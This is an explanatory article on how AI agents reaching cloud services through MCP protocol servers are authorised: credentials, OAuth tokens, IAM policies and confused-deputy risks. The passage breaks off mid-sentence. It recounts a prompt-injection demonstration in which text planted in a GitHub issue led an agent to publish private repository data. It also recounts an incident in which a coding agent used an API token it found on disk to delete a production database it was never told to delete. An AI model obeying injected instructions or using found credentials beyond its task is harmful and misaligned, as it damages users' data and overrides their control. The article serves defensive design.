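# Authorisation and scoping of AI agents' access to infrastructure through protocol servers

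## What is a protocol server, and what decides whether a call through it is allowed?

A protocol server is a program that lets AI agents use another service, such as a cloud platform, a database or a code repository, through tools. A tool is a named function with a written description and a list of its inputs. One tool might list the files in a storage folder, and another might delete a file. When an agent calls a tool, the protocol server turns the call into a request to the underlying service and passes the answer back to the agent.

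Most protocol servers follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard published in November 2024 by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The Model Context Protocol project compares the standard to a USB-C port because it gives many AI applications the same way to connect to many outside systems. Agents connect to those systems through protocol servers. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) defines an agent as software that reaches a language model, runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions, and owns tools that act on its surroundings. An agent can therefore run a command that deletes a file, while a chatbot can only write the command out.

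Several components can stop a tool call. The application that runs the agent can prompt the user for approval first, the protocol server can refuse the request, and the underlying service applies its own access rules. The service checks the identity sent with the request and the permissions attached to that identity, but it never receives the instruction the user typed.

### Hosts, clients and servers

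The Model Context Protocol (MCP) separates the host, the client and the server. The host is the AI application the user runs, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Visual Studio Code. It creates an internal client for each server it connects to, and each client communicates with exactly one server, according to MCP's *Architecture* (2026). In an example from the MCP documentation, Visual Studio Code creates one client when it connects to the server of Sentry, an error-monitoring service, and a second when it connects to a server for the local file system.

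The host keeps the full conversation, handles the user's consent and passes each server only the information it needs. By design, a server cannot read the whole conversation or see into other servers. A storage server told to delete a file therefore doesn't see the discussion that led to the request. Servers can also offer resources (data for the model to read) and prompts (reusable templates), but agents act through tools.

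A protocol server can run in two places, and MCP has a standard transport, or way of carrying messages, for each. With the first, stdio (standard input and output), the client starts the server as a subprocess on the user's own machine, and the two exchange lines of text over the streams that every process has for input and output. This is a local server. According to the MCP documentation quoted by Canale and Soulis, such a server "runs with your user account permissions", so it can open whatever files and stored credentials the user can open.

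A remote server runs as an independent process, often on the computers of the company whose service it exposes, and usually serves many clients. Clients reach it through Streamable HTTP, the second transport in the Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), which sends each message as an ordinary web request to a single address. According to Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, a stdio server shares the host's trust boundary, while an HTTP server has the same access-control duties as any web application.

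"Local" describes where the protocol server runs, but the server can affect systems elsewhere. For example, a storage server on a laptop can delete files in a distant data centre.

### The growth of tools that change things

MCP has spread quickly. Its July 2026 release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026) reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software development kits, the code libraries programmers use to build clients and servers. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported more than 400 million, four times the level at the start of the year. Downloads are a loose measure, since one developer can install the same package many times. Zhou and colleagues counted servers directly by sending an MCP greeting to 28,715 candidate addresses, taken from two search engines that index internet-connected machines. They found 7,973 live remote servers.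 This method would miss servers that sit wholly inside company networks.

What the tools do has changed as well. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, an analysis from the UK AI Security Institute, gathered 177,436 public tools on 19,388 MCP servers, all created between November 2024 and February 2026. About 4,888 of them existed in January 2025, so the stock grew 36-fold in just over a year. Stein used a language model to sort the tools by their direct impact:

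- Perception tools access and read data, as a web search does.
- Reasoning tools analyse data or concepts.
- Action tools change something outside the agent: they edit files, send emails or move money.

Fourteen people with advanced degrees in machine learning each checked 100 of these labels and agreed with 81% of them. Over the sixteen months, action tools' share of usage rose from 27% to 65%. Among tools from legally registered companies, it rose from 21% to 71%. Most of the rise came from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer.

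Stein measured usage by package downloads from two public registries, but could match downloads to only 3,854 of the servers. Each installation counted as one use of every tool on the server, so a developer who installs a server only to read bug reports still adds to the action share if the server also has a tool for closing them. The data also mostly leave out remote servers, which need no download. Without weighting by downloads, action tools make up only 36% of published tools, so the rise reflects developers' choice of servers more than what the typical published tool does.

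The 65% is therefore a better guide to what agents could do than to what they did. This limitation matters little for authorisation, because a permission covers every tool the agent can reach, including those it never calls.

### One tool call from start to finish

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to delete old files from build-temp, a storage bucket that holds the leftovers of past software builds. A bucket is a named container for files on a cloud storage service. The host is already connected to a protocol server for that service.

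Before the developer types anything, the client sends the server a `tools/list` request, and the server returns each tool's name, description and input format. The host combines the lists from all its servers and gives them to the model along with the developer's request. The storage server's tools might include `list_files` and `delete_file`.

The model first produces a call to `list_files` with build-temp as the argument. The host intercepts this output, finds the client that belongs to the storage server, and has that client send the call. The server queries the cloud's storage API (the interface through which programs give the cloud platform orders) and returns the file names and dates as text. The host adds the text to the conversation. The model can now pick out the old files, and for the first of them it produces a second call, which the client sends in this form:

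```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "delete_file",
    "arguments": {
      "bucket": "build-temp",
      "file": "build-0114.zip"
    }
  }
}
```

The host may show the call to the developer for approval before sending it. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call, but leaves the form of approval to the application.

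The server translates the message into a deletion request to the storage API and attaches a credential that the cloud platform recognises. The platform checks the request, deletes the file and reports success. The server returns that report to the client as a result. The model then moves on to the next file or tells the developer that the job is done.

The loop can continue after the platform refuses a call. MCP classes a failure of the underlying API as a tool execution error, which the server returns as an ordinary result with an error flag and a text explanation. Clients should pass such errors to the model so that it can correct the call and try again.

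The message above specifies a tool, a bucket and a file, but not the developer or anyone's permissions. A real request would also carry metadata, such as the protocol version and what the client software can do, but those fields do not establish who the user is. Proof of identity is separate from the message. A remote server receives it in a header of the web request, and a local server reads it from the settings of the machine it runs on.

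The July 2026 revision of MCP made this separation stricter. In older versions, each connection began with a handshake and could then continue as a session, and many descriptions of the protocol still show this. Every request is now self-contained, and over HTTP the client must attach its authorisation to each one.

### Authentication, authorisation and OAuth

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation determines whether that party may do what it asks. Deleting one file can involve both checks twice, first when the client calls the protocol server and again when the protocol server calls the cloud platform.

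For the first approach, MCP relies on OAuth, a standard by which people let an application act for them at some service without handing over their password. OAuth has four roles, and the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) assigns them as follows:

| OAuth role | What it does | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Resource owner | Holds the account or data at stake and grants access | The developer |
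| Client | Makes requests on the owner's behalf | The MCP client inside the coding agent |
| Authorisation server | Asks the owner for consent where necessary and issues tokens | The login service that the protocol server relies on |
| Resource server | Accepts tokens and answers requests | The protocol server |

The authorisation server gives the client an access token, a string of characters that the client presents with every request. The token's scopes and audience limit what the client can do with it. Its scopes are named permissions, such as `files:read`, which the receiving server interprets. Its audience is the one server that should accept it, so a payroll server should reject a token meant for the storage server.

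This authorisation process is optional in MCP and is meant for connections over HTTP. A local server is supposed to take its credentials from its environment instead, such as a key the developer has saved in a settings file.

Zhou and colleagues describe protocol servers that are resource servers to the MCP client and also OAuth clients of a service such as GitHub or Slack. A single call then depends on two separate grants, one for each hop. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) lists the parties that a typical deployment may involve: a user, a host, clients, servers, authorisation servers, and the databases or other services behind them. Different organisations may run these systems.

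### What the cloud platform checks

The cloud platform's identity and access management (IAM) system controls the second call, from the protocol server to the cloud. For example, *Understanding how IAM works*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), defines a principal as a person or application that can request an action on a resource. Every request includes the principal making it, the action, and the resource the action would affect. According to AWS's *Policy evaluation logic*, the platform first authenticates the principal, where the service requires it, and then uses the details of the request to decide whether to allow it.

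The rules for that decision are written in policies, which are short documents made up of statements. Each statement has an effect (allow or deny), the actions it covers and the resources it applies to. If the policy is attached to a resource, the statement also names a principal. One example in AWS's *Policy evaluation for requests within a single account* allows the user carlossalazar to perform every storage action on a bucket named after him. When Carlos tries to save a file to a different bucket, which holds logs, the platform finds a deny statement that applies and refuses the request.

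AWS denies every request by default. A request needs an explicit allow to succeed, and an explicit deny overrides any allow. In the simplest case, with one account and no further layers of policy, the rule for a principal *p*, an action *a* and a resource *r* is:

*p* may do *a* to *r* if at least one applicable statement allows it and no applicable statement denies it.

The developer in the example works under a role, which is a principal that people or programs can take on when they need its permissions. This role allows four actions (list, read, write and delete) on three buckets. Besides build-temp there is app-assets, which holds the images and other files that a live application uses, and customer-backups, which holds copies of customer data. Four actions on three buckets make twelve action-bucket pairs:

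| Bucket | List | Read | Write | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| build-temp | allowed, **needed** | allowed | allowed | allowed, **needed** |
| app-assets | allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| customer-backups | allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed |

The task needs two of the twelve. The agent must list the files in build-temp to see how old they are, and it must delete the old ones. It doesn't need to open any files, because the listing gives their dates, and it doesn't need access to the other two buckets.

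The other ten pairs belong in the role, because a developer who maintains the application may need all of them in a week. But IAM evaluates the principal, the action and the resource, not the afternoon's task. A request under this role to delete a file in customer-backups therefore matches an allow statement, just as the same request for build-temp does.

All this assumes that the request reaches the cloud under the developer's role. A protocol server may instead use its own identity, with wider or narrower permissions than the developer's, and what the agent can do then depends on a different set of pairs.

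## Whose permissions does an agent use when it acts through a protocol server?

Some protocol servers make requests with the credential of the person who typed the instruction. Others use their own credential for every caller.

The agent's effective permissions are easiest to compare as sets of action-bucket pairs, like the twelve pairs in the developer's role. Four sets matter:

- *U* contains the pairs that the platform allows the user personally.
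- *S* contains the pairs that it allows the server's own account.
- *G* contains the pairs that a token covers once the user has consented to it.
- *T* contains the pairs that the server's tools can carry out.

A request succeeds only if every set that applies on its route contains the pair, so the sets on one route combine as an intersection (∩). An agent with several routes to the platform can use any route that allows the request, so routes combine as a union (∪).

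Suppose for now that the storage server has a tool for each of the four actions, and that each tool accepts any bucket name. *T* then contains all twelve pairs and limits nothing. Suppose also that the developer's colleague, a designer, has a role that allows only listing and reading files in app-assets. *U* then contains twelve pairs for the developer and two for the designer.

### A local server with the developer's credentials

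The developer adds the server to one of the host's settings files, often `mcp.json`, and names a credential there, such as a stored profile or a key in an environment variable. When the agent calls `delete_file`, the server signs the deletion request with that credential, and the platform evaluates the developer's role, exactly as if the developer had typed the command. The effective permissions *E* are:

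*E* = *U* ∩ *T*

The agent inherits all twelve pairs, ten more than the clean-up needs. If the designer runs the same server, the designer's agent gets two.

Whoever writes the settings file decides which permissions the agent inherits. According to AWS, developers often choose their administrator credentials, a shared development role or even a production role when their organisation sets no rules. The server can also restrict what the agent does with those permissions. The local server that AWS provides for its own API has a read-only switch, although AWS still calls IAM permissions "the primary security control" in its documentation. With a switch like that on, *T* shrinks to listing and reading, which leaves six of the twelve pairs, so the agent could find the old builds but not delete them. Another switch makes the AWS server prompt the user before any operation that isn't read-only,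 but it is off by default and works only with clients that can show the prompts.

### A managed server that acts as the caller

A cloud provider can also run the protocol server itself. The AWS MCP Server, for example, opened to general use in 2026. AWS identifies callers by its own signed requests rather than by OAuth, so the developer runs a small proxy on the laptop that signs the agent's calls with the local AWS credentials and forwards them to the server. The server then calls the storage service under the developer's identity. AWS says, "The developer's credentials flow through as-is." The platform's log records the developer's role and that the call came through the AWS MCP Server.

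The formula is again *E* = *U* ∩ *T*, with twelve pairs for the developer and two for the designer. Local and AWS-managed servers differ in who can add restrictions. A developer can edit a local server's code to request weaker credentials, but cannot edit a server that AWS runs. But AWS marks every request that comes through its managed servers, and a cloud policy can test for that mark.

With the general release, AWS also stopped requiring a separate permission to use the server. Anyone who can act on AWS can now let an agent do so, unless a policy forbids it.

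### One service account for every caller

In a third arrangement, the operator creates a service account, a principal meant for a program instead of a person, and gives its key to the protocol server. The designer's agent calls the server, the server attaches its own key, and the platform evaluates the service account. Nobody asks what the designer may do:

*E* = *S* ∩ *T*

If the account holds all twelve pairs, the designer's agent gets all twelve. The designer thereby gains ten pairs that the platform never granted them, including the right to delete customer backups.

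Giving the shared account fewer permissions reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the account must still cover everything its callers need. The developer's clean-up needs two pairs in build-temp, and the designer needs two others in app-assets. An account made for just these two people holds all four pairs, so each person gets two they don't need. Each new caller who does a different job adds more pairs that the others don't need.

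The operator can close the gap with a check in the server. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (Kumar, Wang and Manoharan, 2026) describes a gateway, a single entry point through which a company's agents reach dozens of protocol servers. When a person's call is to run under a service account, the gateway identifies the person and attaches the account's credential only after checking that the person may use the account. Without this check, anyone who could reach the tool would inherit the account's full privileges.

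However, a designer who passes the check gets twelve pairs, and one who fails gets none. The gateway leaves decisions about particular records and mailboxes to the underlying service, but here the service checks the account's permissions, not the person's. To limit the designer to two pairs, a server would have to compare every call with the designer's own permissions, so that *E* = *S* ∩ *U* ∩ *T*. It would need to keep a second copy of the platform's rules or query the platform about them before every call.

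Shared credentials are still common. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites an industry figure that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys, while 21.9% treat an agent as a principal in its own right. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes servers for Slack and for AWS cost data that log in once with a powerful credential and reuse it for every call. Anyone who can call the tools can therefore read and post Slack messages or query the company's cloud usage without a credential for either service.

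A service account is still the natural choice when no person is present. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a server for Office 365, Microsoft's mail and calendar suite. When an employee asks for a summary of unread mail, the agent should reach only that employee's mailbox. A nightly job that compiles the team calendar acts for no employee, so it needs its own account, which must not be able to impersonate anyone.

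When several customers share a server, its code has to keep their data separate. Asana, a project-management software company, released an MCP server on 1 May 2025 and took it offline on 4 June after finding a bug. According to the customer notice quoted by UpGuard (2025), the bug could have exposed information from one organisation's Asana domain to MCP users in others. The exposure was limited to the kinds of objects that the MCP user's permissions covered, such as projects and tasks, a limit also reported in TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data*. Asana found no sign that attackers had used the bug or that anyone had viewed the data. Its notice attributed the exposure to a bug in its code and did not describe the server's credentials, so the case is evidence that separation between callers failed, but not that the server used a shared service account.

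### A separate token for each user

The fourth arrangement keeps the person's identity on the second hop even though a different organisation may run the server. The developer signs in. The server, or a gateway in front of it, then obtains a token for the storage service that names the developer, either through a second login in the browser or by exchanging the token it already has. It attaches this token to the developer's calls and a different one to the designer's. The platform evaluates the named person, and the token can narrow the result further:

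*E* = *U* ∩ *G* ∩ *T*

If the developer consents to everything, the agent again gets twelve pairs. If the storage service offers a narrow grant and the developer consents only to listing and deleting in build-temp, the agent gets the two pairs it needs. The designer's agent can never get more than two pairs. Kumar and colleagues state the rule for an agent acting for a user as "inherits, never exceeds".

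| Arrangement | Principal the platform checks | Effective permissions | Developer's agent | Designer's agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local server, user's credentials | The user | *U* ∩ *T* | 12 | 2 |
| Managed server, caller's identity | The user | *U* ∩ *T* | 12 | 2 |
| Service account, no check on the caller | The account | *S* ∩ *T* | 12 | 12 |
| Service account, entitlement check | The account | *S* ∩ *T*, or nothing | 12 or 0 | 12 or 0 |
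| Separate token for each user | The user | *U* ∩ *G* ∩ *T* | Up to 12 | Up to 2 |

Separate tokens move some of the risk rather than removing it. Stevens (2026), in *Whose Authority Reaches the Tools?*, examines a design in which a company's backend obtains such tokens for its employees, and notes that whoever controls the backend can still act as any recently active employee. Some systems also don't support separate tokens. Kumar and colleagues had to connect automation software that accepts only a fixed API key, which cannot identify a user.

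Stevens's design uses different arrangements for different systems. The agent searches documents under the employee's identity, so the results match what the employee could open. It can only propose emails, which the backend sends under the identity of the employee who approved them. For a data warehouse, the agent uses its own identity, because its tasks read a fixed set of tables and passing each employee's identity to the warehouse would take extra machinery. For an outside ticketing service, it uses a token that the employee has consented to, since only the employee can grant access to their account.

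### The confused deputy

The designer with ten extra pairs is an example of the confused deputy problem, which Norm Hardy named in a 1988 paper. A confused deputy is a program that someone induces to carry out a request that its own permissions allow but the requester's do not. The platform has no reason to refuse, because the credential is genuine and the principal is allowed to act.

In the shared-account arrangement the requester calls the server directly, whereas a requester who works through an agent may never contact the server. An agent reads text that strangers wrote, and its language model can mistake an instruction in that text for part of its task, a failure called prompt injection. The agent then carries out the stranger's instruction with the permissions of whoever it works for.

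*GitHub MCP Exploited* (Invariant Labs, 2025) demonstrated this with the official protocol server for GitHub, the code-hosting service. Invariant Labs, a security company, set up an account with one public repository and several private ones. The agent ran Claude 4 Opus in Claude Desktop and could access all of them through the user's account. Outsiders could only open issues (bug reports or requests) in the public repository. Invariant Labs placed instructions in one such issue and, as the user, asked the agent to look through the open issues. The agent then read the private repositories and published details from them in the public one, including the names of private projects, a plan to move abroad and the user's salary.

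Invariant Labs found no fault in the server's code. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* also attributes the attack's reach to the server working on the user's account, which lets the agent see what the user can see. The attack was a demonstration on an account made for the purpose. Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, but according to Invariant Labs, many users switch to "Always Allow" and stop watching.

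Checking who the caller was would not have helped, because the caller owned the account. A separate token for each user would have helped only if it covered fewer repositories. Invariant Labs recommends limiting the agent to the repositories it needs. It also proposes a rule, enforced by its own product, that allows one repository per session, so an agent that has read the public issues cannot then open the private code. MCP has other confused-deputy problems in its login process, where an attacker exploits an earlier consent or a server forwards a token meant for someone else.

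### How the choice of tools changes access

So far *T* has held all twelve pairs. A server can offer much less, and its limits then apply whatever the credential allows. With the developer's full role behind it, the storage server would give these results:

| Tools on the server | Pairs in *T* | The agent's pairs |
|---|---|---|
| List the files in build-temp | 1 | 1 |
| List and delete files in build-temp | 2 | 2 |
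| List and delete files in any bucket | 6 | 6 |
| Run any storage operation | 12 | 12 |

The server whose two tools work only on build-temp gives the agent exactly the access the clean-up needs, without changing the developer's role. If the same two tools accept a bucket name as an argument, the agent gains four pairs, including deletion in customer-backups, even if the tools' names stay the same.

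A short tool list is therefore a poor sign of narrow access. AWS describes its managed server as having a small, fixed set of tools, but one of them, `call_aws`, can run any of more than 15,000 API operations. *T* then contains practically everything on the platform, so *U* ∩ *T* is *U*, and the agent can use every permission in the role. Another tool, `run_script`, runs a short Python program on the AWS side in an environment that cannot reach the developer's files or shell. This protects the developer's laptop, but the program still inherits the developer's IAM permissions, so its access to the three buckets is unchanged.

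A tool can also give an agent more access than its description indicates. Huang and colleagues examined a server with a tool that runs commands in Git, the version-control program. The server passes the agent's arguments to Git unchecked, and a user can configure Git to start other programs, so the tool can in effect run any command that the server's own process may run. *Platform MCP security*, the documentation of monday.com's server, describes a stricter design in which each tool corresponds to a structured API call and the server executes no free-form commands. The server's OAuth tokens carry only the user's own permissions.

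Even the narrowest tools limit only the calls that pass through them. Coding agents usually have a shell, a tool for running commands on the developer's machine, and AWS points out that an agent can use it to call the cloud directly with whatever credentials it finds there. For the developer's agent, with the two fixed tools on one route and the full role on the other, the union is:

*E* = (*U* ∩ *T*) ∪ *U* = *U*

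The two carefully chosen pairs become twelve again.

A coding agent took this second route, without a protocol server, when it deleted PocketOS's production database in April 2026. PocketOS provides software for rental businesses and kept its data with the hosting company Railway. The agent, which ran Claude Opus 4.6 in the editor Cursor, deleted the database within nine seconds, and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

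Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that the agent found a Railway API token on the user's machine and called the API directly. The token had account scope, the widest that Railway offers, which covers every project in every workspace the user belongs to. In a statement quoted by The Daily WTF, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, said that the company had created the token only to add and remove web domains, and that Railway's process included no warning that it could also delete data. Railway recovered the database and has since changed the API so that a deletion takes effect only after 48 hours.

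Abdelwahab writes that a suitable, narrower token existed but that Railway's interface didn't make the choice obvious. Even a token for the production project might have allowed the deletion, because Railway's workspace and project tokens, as the post describes them, limit where the holder can act but not what they can do there.

The post offers Railway's own MCP server as a safer route. Users log in through the browser, choose which workspaces and projects the agent may reach, and leave no token on disk. These steps do restrict *G* and *T*. But predefined tools don't justify Abdelwahab's conclusion that "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". GitHub's server also had a fixed set of tools, and a token left on disk last year stays usable after the new server is installed.

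### Missing tool checks and concentrated privilege

Otsuka and colleagues list several ways in which authorisation fails in MCP. One is that individual tools have no authentication, so an agent that has logged in to a server can use every tool on it. Another is that an attacker who takes over one server obtains the permissions behind all its tools.

MCP leaves authorisation checks on individual tools to whoever builds the server, and builders handle them differently. Huang and colleagues analysed the code of 6,137 servers, tracing the path from each tool call to the operation it triggers and looking for a check that applied to the current caller. Where the code was inconclusive, they ran the tool to see whether it succeeded. They classed 2,846 servers (46.4%) as insecure because they had no check, reused an earlier login or checked inconsistently. They classed 2,554 as enforcing authorisation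 correctly at every call. Their breakdown does not account for the other 737.

Popularity did not predict quality. Only 35% of servers with more than 1,000 GitHub stars (a rough measure of popularity) passed. Cloud and infrastructure servers did best, at 54%, though there were only about 70 of them.

The analysis missed between 8% and 10% of the authorisation it should have found, so some servers in the insecure group may check their callers. The sample also includes local servers, and a server that accepts messages only from the client that started it has no second caller who could exploit a remembered login. Passing the test does not prove that a server sets separate permissions for separate tools, because it may validate the same token at every call and still open every tool to anyone who holds it. The 2,554 servers that passed are therefore an upper limit on the number that set permissions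 tool by tool.

Such servers exist. When a person calls directly, the gateway of Kumar and colleagues checks whether the person's role or scope covers the particular tool before it forwards the call, and the underlying service then applies its own rules to the same person. Because of this second check, a server that fails to check the tool still can't take the designer beyond two pairs, provided the user's identity reaches the platform. A missing tool check does most damage when the server uses a shared account, since that check is then the only thing keeping the designer from the other ten pairs.

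The point about concentration is stronger. If a server holds one credential for all its tools, an attacker who compromises it gains access to all of them at once, and per-call checks don't help if the attacker controls the code that performs them. Builders can limit this risk by using separate credentials. AWS describes agents that open each server connection with a different set, so that one connection might only list files while another deletes them. A gateway instead concentrates the risk by holding tokens and keys for dozens of services. Kumar and colleagues accept this because the company can then revoke a departing employee's access in one place, where previously it had to contact every server team.

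### Should an agent inherit a person's permissions?

The strongest reason for inheritance is that the rules already exist. A company has already decided which employees may delete which files, and those decisions apply to an agent acting as an employee from its first call. When the developer leaves the team and loses access to customer-backups, the agent loses it too. Separate rules for agents would need the same maintenance, and if someone forgot to update one, an agent could keep access that its user had lost. Tabata similarly argues that MCP requires consistent use of the established access management model, not a fundamentally new one.

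Otsuka and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion and want identity systems for agents designed from first principles. They disagree partly because they are considering a different case. They grant that OAuth works well when one person delegates to one program, which is the situation of the developer with one agent and one storage server. Their objection concerns chains in which an agent passes work to a second agent and that agent to a third, since no production-ready standard lets the last service trace the authority back to a person.

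A more immediate objection, even with a single agent, is that companies give people wide roles because they expect them to use judgement. AWS gives the example of an administrator whose role allows every storage operation, but who knows which resources are in production and what damage a deletion would do. An agent with the same role can make thousands of calls in seconds. It may mistake production data for temporary files, reach a wrong conclusion, or follow a stranger's instruction. Abdelwahab adds that an agent acts on its interpretation of the task, which can drift. Nobody had told the PocketOS agent to delete a database, but it treated deletion as a step towards fixing something else.

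An agent that inherits its user's permissions can never do more than that user is allowed to do. This protects well against one person gaining another's access, as in the Asana case or with the designer. In the GitHub demonstration and at PocketOS, however, the account's owner was allowed to take every action that caused the damage, so even a perfect system of inheritance would have permitted both.

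Narrowing the person's role would limit both the agent and the person, because the platform treats them as one principal. AWS therefore recommends either a separate, narrower role for agents or an extra rule that applies only to requests from agents. In the running example, such a rule could deny deletion in app-assets and customer-backups. The agent would keep ten of the twelve pairs, including the two it needs, and the developer would keep all twelve. The rule would work only on a route where the platform can distinguish the agent's requests from the developer's.

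## How does a protocol server check the tokens it receives, and do deployed servers do it properly?

Before a protocol server can act for the developer or refuse the designer, it must identify which of them is calling. Over HTTP, it uses the access token attached to the request. MCP uses bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them, so the server must also check that the right authorisation server issued the token, and issued it only for this server.

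The steps below follow the July 2026 revision of MCP. In the running example, the storage server now runs remotely, and the company's login service acts as its authorisation server.

### Finding the login service

The client's first request carries no token, so the storage server refuses it with the HTTP status 401 (Unauthorized). A response header usually gives the address of a small file called the protected resource metadata, which lists the authorisation servers that the storage server relies on. The response can also list the scopes the client should request. If the header gives no address, the client looks for the file in standard places on the server's site. The client can then send the developer to the correct login page, even for a server it has not connected to before, without anyone having to find and paste the address by hand and risk getting it wrong.

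The client next downloads a second file from the login service. The file contains the addresses of the login page and the token endpoint, which hands out tokens, and the login service's identifier, called the issuer. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026) requires the client to discard the file if this issuer differs from the one the client used to find the file. Without that rule, an attacker could publish a file that lists a legitimate login service as the issuer but gives the address of the attacker's token endpoint.

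These downloads carry their own risk because the client fetches addresses supplied by an unknown server. A hostile protocol server could list an address inside the client's network, such as that of the metadata service where programs on a cloud machine get their credentials. This attack is called server-side request forgery. The Model Context Protocol project recommends in its security guidance that clients refuse private network addresses, require encrypted connections and apply the same rules to redirects.

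### Registering the client

In ordinary OAuth, a software company often registers its application by hand with each service it wants to use. MCP can't rely on that, because any host may try to connect to any server. Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) gives three ways for a client to obtain an identifier, in this order of preference:

1. Pre-registration. The client's maker or the user has already registered the client with the login service and saved the identifier.
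2. A client ID metadata document. The identifier is itself a web address, where the client's maker publishes a file. The file gives the client's name and its redirect addresses, the places to which the login service may send the browser after a login.
3. Dynamic client registration. The client sends its name and redirect addresses to an open endpoint and receives a new identifier on the spot.

An open registration endpoint can't verify what a registrant submits, so an attacker can register a client under a familiar name with a redirect address they control. With a metadata document, the login service fetches the file, checks that the identifier inside it exactly matches the file's address, and accepts only the redirect addresses listed there. An attacker who uses another client's identifier can't add an address to that client's file. Carleton and Parecki (2025) proposed this method for MCP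 in *Enable URL-based Client Registration using OAuth Client ID Metadata Documents*, and the July 2026 revision deprecated dynamic registration in its favour.

Metadata documents cannot by themselves prevent one desktop program from impersonating another, according to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations*. A coding agent on a laptop usually receives the browser's redirect at localhost, an address that means "this machine", so its metadata document lists a localhost address. Another program on the same laptop can present the same public identifier and listen at that address. The login page must therefore show the host name of the redirect address, and it should also warn the user when a client lists only localhost.

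The July revision also ties stored client credentials to the issuer that created them. If the storage server's metadata later points to a different login service, the client has to register again there. An attacker who takes over the server therefore can't name a new login service and collect the secret that the client uses at the old one.

### Getting a token for one server

The client now opens the developer's browser at the login page. After the developer logs in and consents, the login service sends the browser back to the client with an authorisation code, a short-lived string that the client can exchange for a token. Anyone who intercepts the code could try to exchange it first.

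PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange) protects the code. Before the login, the client invents a random string, the verifier, and sends only a hash of it, the challenge:

*challenge* = BASE64URL(SHA-256(*verifier*))

SHA-256 is easy to compute but impractical to reverse, and BASE64URL writes the result as plain text. When the client later exchanges the code, it also sends the verifier, which the login service hashes and compares with the challenge. A thief who has only the code fails this check. PKCE matters more in MCP than in a traditional web application because, as Zhou and colleagues point out, a program on a user's machine can't reliably protect a permanent secret. If the login service's metadata doesn't show support for PKCE, the client must stop.

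PKCE proves only that the party exchanging the code is the party that began the login. If an attacker begins the login and tricks the developer into finishing it, the attacker holds the verifier and passes the test.

The client includes a `resource` parameter that names the storage server in both the login request and the token request. The login service can then write that name into the token as its audience. This stops a token for one server from giving access to another that trusts the same login service. The previous revision of the official Model Context Protocol specification already required clients to send the parameter, even to login services that ignore it.

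The check on the issuer is newer. An agent that connects to many servers may use many login services, and one of them may be hostile. In a mix-up attack, the hostile service redirects the developer's browser to an honest one. The honest service issues a code, but the client sends it to the hostile service because it still has that service recorded as the one handling the login.

To prevent this, the client records the expected issuer before it opens the browser. The response that returns the code can include a field called `iss`, which names the service that issued it. The client compares the two names character by character before it sends the code anywhere, and stops if they differ. The Model Context Protocol project's July announcement said this "closes an authorization-server mix-up hole", but login services should send the field and don't have to. If a service neither sends nor advertises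 it, the client proceeds without the check. According to the specification, a later revision is expected to make the field compulsory.

### What the server checks on every call

The client now has a token and attaches it to each request. Tokens come in different formats, and some are unreadable strings that the server has to look up. The contents of a readable one might look like this, with shortened names in place of full addresses:

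```json
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "sub": "developer",
  "aud": "storage-server",
  "scope": "files:list files:delete"
}
```

The server checks that the token is genuine and unexpired, then checks that the audience field, `aud`, names that server. It returns another 401 if the token is invalid or expired. If the token is valid but its scopes don't cover the operation, the server returns 403 (Forbidden), and the client can then ask the user to grant more scopes.

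Suppose the designer also connects an agent to a small protocol server that makes charts, and that server turns out to be malicious. Each time the agent calls it, the chart server receives a genuine token with the designer's name on it. If the storage server skipped the audience check, the chart server's operator could send it that token and list the company's files as the designer.

The check depends on the login service, which the server's builder may not control. If that service ignores the `resource` parameter, it may issue tokens without a usable audience. MCP then requires the server to verify in some other way that it is the token's intended recipient, but does not specify how.

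A token that passes validation identifies the caller and its scopes, but not the credential the storage server will use when it calls the next system. If the server uses a shared service account, it can validate the designer's token correctly and still delete a customer backup with its own key.

These checks do not protect the key that a local server reads from a settings file. Authorisation is also optional in MCP, so a remote server that accepts requests from anyone still conforms to the standard.

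### Why a server must not forward the token

MCP forbids token passthrough, in which a server forwards a token it has received to another API. A builder might do this with a valid token because the storage API also has to identify the caller.

If the storage API checks audiences properly, it accepts the forwarded token only if the token names the API, in which case the protocol server should have rejected it. A protocol server that accepts tokens meant for other services will also accept one that an attacker stole from an unrelated program, and will then carry out the attacker's requests. If the API doesn't check audiences, the same token works at both services, and an attacker who compromises either can use it at the other.

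Passthrough also weakens any limits the protocol server adds, because a client that holds a token valid at the API can call the API directly and bypass the server's rate limits and request filters. It makes investigations harder too. The protocol server may be unable to read a token meant for the API, and so unable to tell its clients apart, and the API's log can show requests as coming from a different source than the server that forwarded them.

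The Model Context Protocol guidance also supports using separate tokens for the two hops even if a server only relays requests today, because its builders may need to add controls later and separate tokens would make that easier.

The permitted method is for the protocol server to obtain a separate second token for each user from the storage service's own authorisation server. This rule covers OAuth tokens. AWS's managed server works outside this flow and uses signed requests to carry the developer's identity through to the storage service.

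### When a remembered consent lets a stranger in

The second login creates the consent form of the confused deputy problem. Suppose the storage service belongs to another company and doesn't let clients register themselves. The protocol server holds one fixed client ID there and uses it for all its users. Towards agents, it offers dynamic registration. The attack then runs as follows:

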